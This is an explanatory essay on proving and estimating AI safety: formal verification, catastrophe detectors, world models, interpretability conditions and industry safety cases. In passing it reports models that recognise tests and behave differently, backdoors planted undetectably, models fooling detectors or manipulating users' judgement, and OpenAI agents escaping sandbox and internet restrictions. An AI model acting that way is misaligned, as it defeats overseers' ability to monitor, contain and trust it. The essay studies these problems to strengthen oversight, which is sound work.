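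ARC's stronger argument is that the explanation follows the training process. If training built a trigger, some change to the weights created it, and the reason for that change was present in the training data at the time. It is unknown whether an algorithm could recognise its significance. According to Matolcsi, ARC researchers usually gave the full plan a 10 to 20 percent chance of success, while Matolcsi put it at about zero.

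### Planted triggers and ordinary training

Cryptographers have shown that, under standard assumptions, someone who controls training can plant certain behaviours that no efficient method can detect. The planting is deliberate and usually relies on a secret key, so these results don't show that ordinary training produces such behaviour.

There is some reason to think that dangerous behaviour would rarely escape all three. When a ReLU unit is off, small changes to its incoming weights don't affect the output, so training gets no signal to adjust them. If the third unit in the extended example is off on every training input, training will neither build its trigger nor correct it. Dangerous behaviour that nobody planted is therefore more likely to come from computations that were active and useful during training. For example, a model may learn to recognise tests and behave differently in them.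 Researchers can look for such computations on ordinary inputs, as Anthropic's researchers did with Claude Sonnet 4.5, but they may not realise what these computations will do in a new situation.

The cryptographic results matter more when an untrusted supplier provides the finished weights, or when a model becomes capable enough to hide its own computations. The no-coincidence conjecture is more relevant to ordinary training because it concerns typical circuits, not ones designed by an adversary. But Dunbar and Aaronson's theorem describes untrained networks, and nobody has proved a comparable result for trained ones.

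## How could the three be combined to support a safety claim?

A developer might want to claim that a language model "causes no serious harm". None of the three methods can work with that claim directly, because harm is not a property of the network's output, which is a probability for each word piece that could come next. A verifier could prove that these probabilities always lie between 0 and 1, but as Hatfield-Dodds points out in a talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*, people want assurance about something at a higher level. Whether a text does harm depends on who reads it and what they do next. The same instructions for growing bacteria can help a hospital technician or a terrorist.

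Someone therefore has to replace the claim with a precise one. Researchers have proposed three kinds of replacement: a formal specification combined with a model of the world, a program that judges outputs, and a condition on the network's internal features.

### A specification with a world model

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple and colleagues, 2024) defines a guaranteed safe AI system as one that comes with a quantitative safety guarantee built from three components. The safety specification states a property the system should have, the world model describes how the environment behaves, and the verifier shows that the system meets the specification according to the world model. If the right world model is unknown, the verifier can use a set of world models or a probability distribution over them. The guarantee can also be weaker than a proof, such as a bound on the probability that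 the system violates the specification.

Suppose the output y of the running example is the speed, in metres per second, that the network commands for a robot arm, and that the arm can injure someone when moving faster than 1.2 m/s. The proof that y never exceeds 1 covers only the commanded speed. If the arm in the world model never moves more than 10 percent faster than commanded, the verifier can prove that the arm's real speed stays at or below 1.1 m/s. If more cautious engineers allow for 30 percent, the bound rises to 1.3 m/s and the proof fails, even if the arm never moves that fast. If a worn motor overshoots by 30 percent while the world model still allows for only 10, the arm can injure someone even though the proof remains valid.

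Dalrymple and colleagues want a cautious world model, one that covers every future effect relevant to the specification and, where feasible, overestimates those effects.

Hatfield-Dodds objects that this leaves the problem unsolved, because someone still has to show that the world model is accurate enough and that the verification is sound. Hatfield-Dodds thinks the time would be better spent working out directly which threats people are worried about. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules from which to prove things, and that even with such rules, accurate enough data would be very hard to obtain. Dickson writes that engineers have understood practical limits of this kind for decades, and that people should be extremely sceptical that formal verification will soon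 give strong guarantees against major AI threats.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, written by a co-author of the proposal, calls these the two most substantive critiques. Part of the answer is that the original definition doesn't require a complete model of the world. How much detail the model needs depends on the specification and on where people use the system. This is a good answer for a robot arm, which needs a model of its motor but not of the weather. It is much weaker for a chatbot, because its text affects the world through what its readers decide to do.

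One participant in the discussion of that reply calls it "risible" to claim that conservative bounds can be both sound and tight enough to be useful. The same person thinks monitoring a system while it runs is an excellent idea, but pointless for anyone who believes they have a guarantee. Calling it pointless seems mistaken, because the guarantee holds only if the world model does, and a monitor can check that. On the robot arm, a sensor could cut the power whenever the real speed exceeds the command by more than 10 percent, which is exactly when the proof stops applying.

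Engineers are unlikely to write the world model by hand for complicated environments. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that AI agents learn two versions of it, one to make predictions and a symbolic one for a verifier to analyse. It cites earlier work in which researchers could measure the error of such an abstraction. But a world model that predicts well on average can still be wrong in the cases that matter. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a survey of 163 works, concludes that predictive accuracy alone doesn't establish safety, because errors in observation, memory, planning or feedback can lead to unsafe decisions and persist when the model is updated.

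### A program that judges outputs

The catastrophe detector proposed by ARC avoids describing the world in advance. The detector C examines the output M(x) and returns 1 if it is catastrophic and 0 otherwise. The safety claim then becomes a statement about an average:

E[C(M(x))] ≤ one in a million, for x drawn from the input distribution.

This is precise even if nobody can write down the rule C follows, because C is itself a program. The four-step plan described by the Alignment Research Center researcher requires only a well-defined function that scores outputs or states of the world.

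The claim is about the detector's verdicts, however, and these can differ from the truth in two ways. Let p be the true rate of catastrophic outputs, m the share of them that C misses, and f the share of harmless outputs that it wrongly flags. Then

E[C(M(x))] = (1 − m)p + f(1 − p).

If p is one in a million and f is one in 10,000, the average is about one in 10,000, and nearly all of it comes from false alarms. Even a perfect estimate of that average could not support a claim of one in a million. Misses are more dangerous because they make the average too low. If C misses half of the catastrophes and raises no false alarms, the average is half the true rate. Training the model to reduce the average can make this worse, because it removes the catastrophes that C detects and may leave the others. In the extreme case, m rises to 1 and the average falls to zero while catastrophes continue.

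ARC believes that its research can eventually deal with models that learn to fool the detector, perhaps through mechanistic anomaly detection.

It is also unclear what the detector should count as good. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) researcher notes that nobody has found a short set of mathematical rules that captures morality. The researcher prefers an AI that helps its user as the user currently wishes and leaves hard questions to the user's later judgement. But such an AI could score well by influencing that judgement, so the technical problem is to distinguish an AI that makes the world good from one that makes the user believe it is good. The researcher considers this the most neglected part of ARC's agenda and doesn't expect to be able to test solutions for years.

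### A condition on internal features

A safety claim can also refer to the network's internals. In the running example, a suitable condition is that the two hidden units are never both active. A verifier can prove this, and since neither unit exceeds 1 on [−1, 1], y never exceeds 1 either.

The condition is useful because simple arithmetic connects it to the output. In a language model, a comparable condition might be that a feature labelled "pathogen" stays below a threshold whenever the model answers a request. But the link between that feature and real harm is known only from observation, and the feature may not activate if someone rewords the request.

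Ladner and Althoff account for rewording in the specification itself. For each word in a sentence, they form the smallest convex region containing the vectors that represent its synonyms. The allowed inputs are all the combinations of points from these regions. A sentence in which ten words have five possible versions each has about 10 million variants, and this set includes them all without listing them. A verifier that could propagate the set through the whole model would prove which features persist under every such rewording. As described earlier, no current verifier can do that, and even such a proof would not show that a feature's name is correct.

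Conditions on internals are already used as alarms. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, activation probes are the first layer of OpenAI's monitoring, and other models then review what the probes flag. An alarm can be useful without a proof that it catches everything, but the absence of an alert is then only weak evidence of safety.

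Each of the three replacements leaves a gap between the precise claim and real harm. A world model is most convincing for a machine that affects its surroundings in a few measurable ways. A detector is more realistic for open-ended text, and it yields a rate that an estimator can approximate. A condition on features is the easiest to check while a model runs, but it has the weakest connection to what happens outside the model.

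### What one method can hand to another

Once the claim is precise, the three methods can divide the work. The extended example, with 40 extra inputs that are each 0 or 1, shows how:

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) + 2 ReLU(b₁ + b₂ + … + b₄₀ − 39).

Interpretation suggests that the third unit switches on only when all 40 extra inputs are 1. A verifier can check this. If any of the 40 is 0, their sum is at most 39, so the third unit outputs 0 and y is at most 1. An estimator that treats the 40 inputs as independent gives the remaining case, in which all of them are 1, a probability of 2⁻⁴⁰, so y exceeds 1.2 on about one input in 1.1 trillion.

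This arrangement doesn't require anyone to trust the interpretation, because the proof would have failed if the researcher had misread the third unit. The verifier might also have returned a counterexample. Proofs based on an explanation have already exposed gaps in it, as happened with the networks that combine permutations.

If the 40 inputs share a cause that nobody has pointed out, the proof is still correct, but the failure rate may be far higher than the estimate. The combined result depends on both the proof and the estimate, so it can't be more certain than the estimate. Developers should therefore report it as an estimate, even if much of the reasoning behind it is proved.

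The same would be true of a compact proof that estimated the leftover noise in a network's weights instead of bounding it.

Verifiers can also use one another's results. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists compositional verification as a research direction. In this approach, engineers build systems from smaller verified components, starting with the hardware. This could close the gap between proofs that assume exact real-number arithmetic and the rounded arithmetic that computers perform.

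### A combined calculation

The following numbers are invented to show how a proof and a test would fit together. Suppose that a verifier has excluded all failures for inputs in a region R. At most one input in 1,000 falls outside R, and at most one in 1,000 of those causes a failure. Then

P(failure) = P(in R) × 0 + P(outside R) × P(failure if outside R) ≤ 1/1,000 × 1/1,000,

which is one in a million.

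By the rule of three, establishing the last of these figures takes about 3,000 runs without a failure on inputs from outside R. Only one draw in 1,000 falls outside R, so collecting those inputs takes about 3 million draws. Testing the whole claim directly would take about as many, so the proof doesn't reduce the number of inputs the tester must collect.

It saves work on each input, provided that checking whether an input lies in R is quick. If an investigator needs ten minutes to judge one output, 3,000 outputs take 500 hours and 3 million take 500,000 hours. A tester who could generate inputs outside R directly would also avoid most of the draws, but these inputs would have to follow the same distribution as real inputs outside R, and the tester would still need separate evidence that only one input in 1,000 falls there.

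Combining the two measured figures also lowers confidence. If each bound holds with 95 percent confidence, both together are only guaranteed to hold with 90 percent confidence. Restoring 95 percent for the pair requires 97.5 percent for each, which raises the number of clean runs needed from about 3,000 to about 3,700.

Only the proof inside R is independent of the input distribution. The other two figures can change after release:

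| Inputs after release | Share outside R | Failure rate outside R | Overall bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| As assumed | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| More unusual requests | 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Only unusual requests | All | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| An attacker repeats one known failure | All | All | No protection |

A mechanistic estimate could replace the 3,000 runs, which would help if failures outside R were too rare to sample. It would still need a description of the inputs. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants to learn that description from data and then reason mechanistically about the network. In the simplest case, the inputs follow a Gaussian distribution with a known variance and an unknown mean. The method uses T samples to estimate the mean, then calculates the network's average output over the resulting Gaussian. The squared error shrinks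 in proportion to 1/T, as it does for ordinary sampling, but is smaller by a constant factor. Real chatbot requests have no such simple form, and the ARC researcher writes that ARC has spent very little time on this part of the plan.

The calculation also assumes that R contains almost all of the inputs. Local robustness proofs cover such small regions that practically every new photograph falls outside them. The share of inputs outside R is then close to 1, and the proof contributes almost nothing to the overall bound.

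### Extracting a program and verifying that

Another option is to extract the learned algorithm from the network, write it as ordinary code and verify the code. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* calls this verifiable program synthesis. For the running example, the extracted program would be "if x is negative, return −x; otherwise return x". The proof that it never returns more than 1.2 on [−1, 1] has two short cases.

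If the program replaces the network, it only has to meet the specification and do its job well enough, and nobody has to show that the two agree. If the network stays in use, a verifier must also prove that the network's output is always close to the program's, as with certified circuits. Suppose the program never returns more than 1 and the two outputs never differ by more than 0.2. This proves that the network's output never exceeds 1.2, but a tolerance of 0.3 would be too loose to prove that limit.

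The results so far come from small networks. *The Singapore Consensus* cites Michaud's work for this approach. In 2024, Michaud and colleagues reported that an automatic method had produced correct Python programs for 32 of 62 simple algorithmic tasks. The method takes a recurrent network trained on the task and looks for a way to read its hidden values as whole numbers or bits. This turns the network into a table of states and transitions, and the method then searches for a short formula that reproduces the table. The resulting programs are easy to check because the tasks have exact answers.

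Extraction will probably lose some of the network's abilities. *The Singapore Consensus* compares this to a physicist who can program a rocket-steering algorithm but can't write down how they recognise their own mother. The approach therefore suits steering better than recognition, and steering is also the task for which engineers can most easily write a specification.

A short program isn't necessarily easy to verify, either. The Alignment Research Center researcher gives the example of AlphaZero, a network that learned board games by playing against itself. The rules of the games, the training algorithm and a random seed determine all of its weights, so a short program describes it completely. But that program has to repeat the entire training before it can choose a move. Proving anything about its moves would be at least as hard as proving it about the finished network.

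### What current safety cases rest on

Engineers in aviation and nuclear power already combine different kinds of evidence in a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. "Acceptably" allows for some remaining risk, as does *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), which takes "safe enough" to mean that a system poses no unacceptable risk. A safety case can therefore include proofs, estimates and test results, as long as it explains how they support the conclusion.

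In *Safety cases*, a set of sketches, Anthropic's alignment researchers take a similar view. They consider a mathematical guarantee of real-world safety probably infeasible and ask instead for a clear, checkable argument that ideally ends in a bound on the probability of a catastrophe. A result like the one-in-a-million calculation would have that form.

The documents that companies proposed or published in 2025 and 2026 are less quantitative. *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a comparison from 2025, quotes a commitment to develop an "affirmative case" that identifies the most immediate risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and explains how the developer has reduced them to acceptable levels. Since 2026, Anthropic's policy has called for Risk Reports every three to six months, covering threat models, evidence, countermeasures and reviews of past decisions. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic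 Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, observes that the policy asks for a strong argument but that Anthropic can change its contents at any time, so outsiders have to rely on trust.

OpenAI turned to safety cases after several incidents in which its agents escaped their restrictions. In August 2026 it held back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), the company first wanted more evidence of alignment from smaller training runs and evaluations.

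On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run. The company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, and do not address how a company uses or releases the finished model.

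The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes three main supports for the argument:

- **Alignment training.** Developers should clean up the training tasks so that models don't earn rewards by cheating. They should also track whether models recognise tests, and set thresholds that block further progress.
- **Containment.** Developers should use models from their own training runs to attack the isolated environments, called sandboxes, in which they train models.
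- **Monitoring.** A live system should detect misaligned actions, alert a person on call and pause the run automatically. Records of what agents did should be tamper-proof.

The guidelines also call for several senior managers to review each safety case, and any one of them could stop the run, the Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Thezvi welcomes the list but doubts that following all of it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. Thezvi also objects that a model's attempt to cause harm should count as an incident even if a safeguard stops it.

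By November, safety cases had become part of OpenAI's process. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that the company can't yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm during research, so it depends heavily on sandboxes and other security. OpenAI now trains frontier models without live internet access and has its strongest models try to break out of the sandboxes.

Most of the argument rests on observed behaviour, security and the people who make the decisions. Interpretability contributes probes and could help show whether a model recognises tests. None of the measures involves a proof about a network or a failure rate deduced from its weights.

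The three methods could still improve such an argument. OpenAI uses several layers of protection so that one can stop a failure that another misses. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that alignment training, containment and monitoring each fail one time in 100. If their failures are independent, all three fail together one time in a million. But a single cause, such as a stolen administrator password, might disable both containment and monitoring just when a model misbehaves. If all three layers fail together in this way one time in 10,000, the true rate is about 100 times the estimate. Anyone who multiplies the figures is making a heuristic argument and should search for common causes as carefully as ARC would search a network for hidden structure.

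Formal verification is most promising for the software around the model. The requirement "no data leaves this cluster except through these channels" is far more precise than "the model causes no serious harm", and it concerns conventional code and network settings. In September, one of OpenAI's agents got through a gap in the company's internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot. A verifier with an accurate description of the network could have searched for such a gap in advance. Even in the sceptical discussion of guaranteed safe AI, one participant considers better software security the most useful part of the programme. Such a proof would cover only the routes in the description, though, and would not prevent harm that passes through a permitted channel, such as a dangerous answer to a user.
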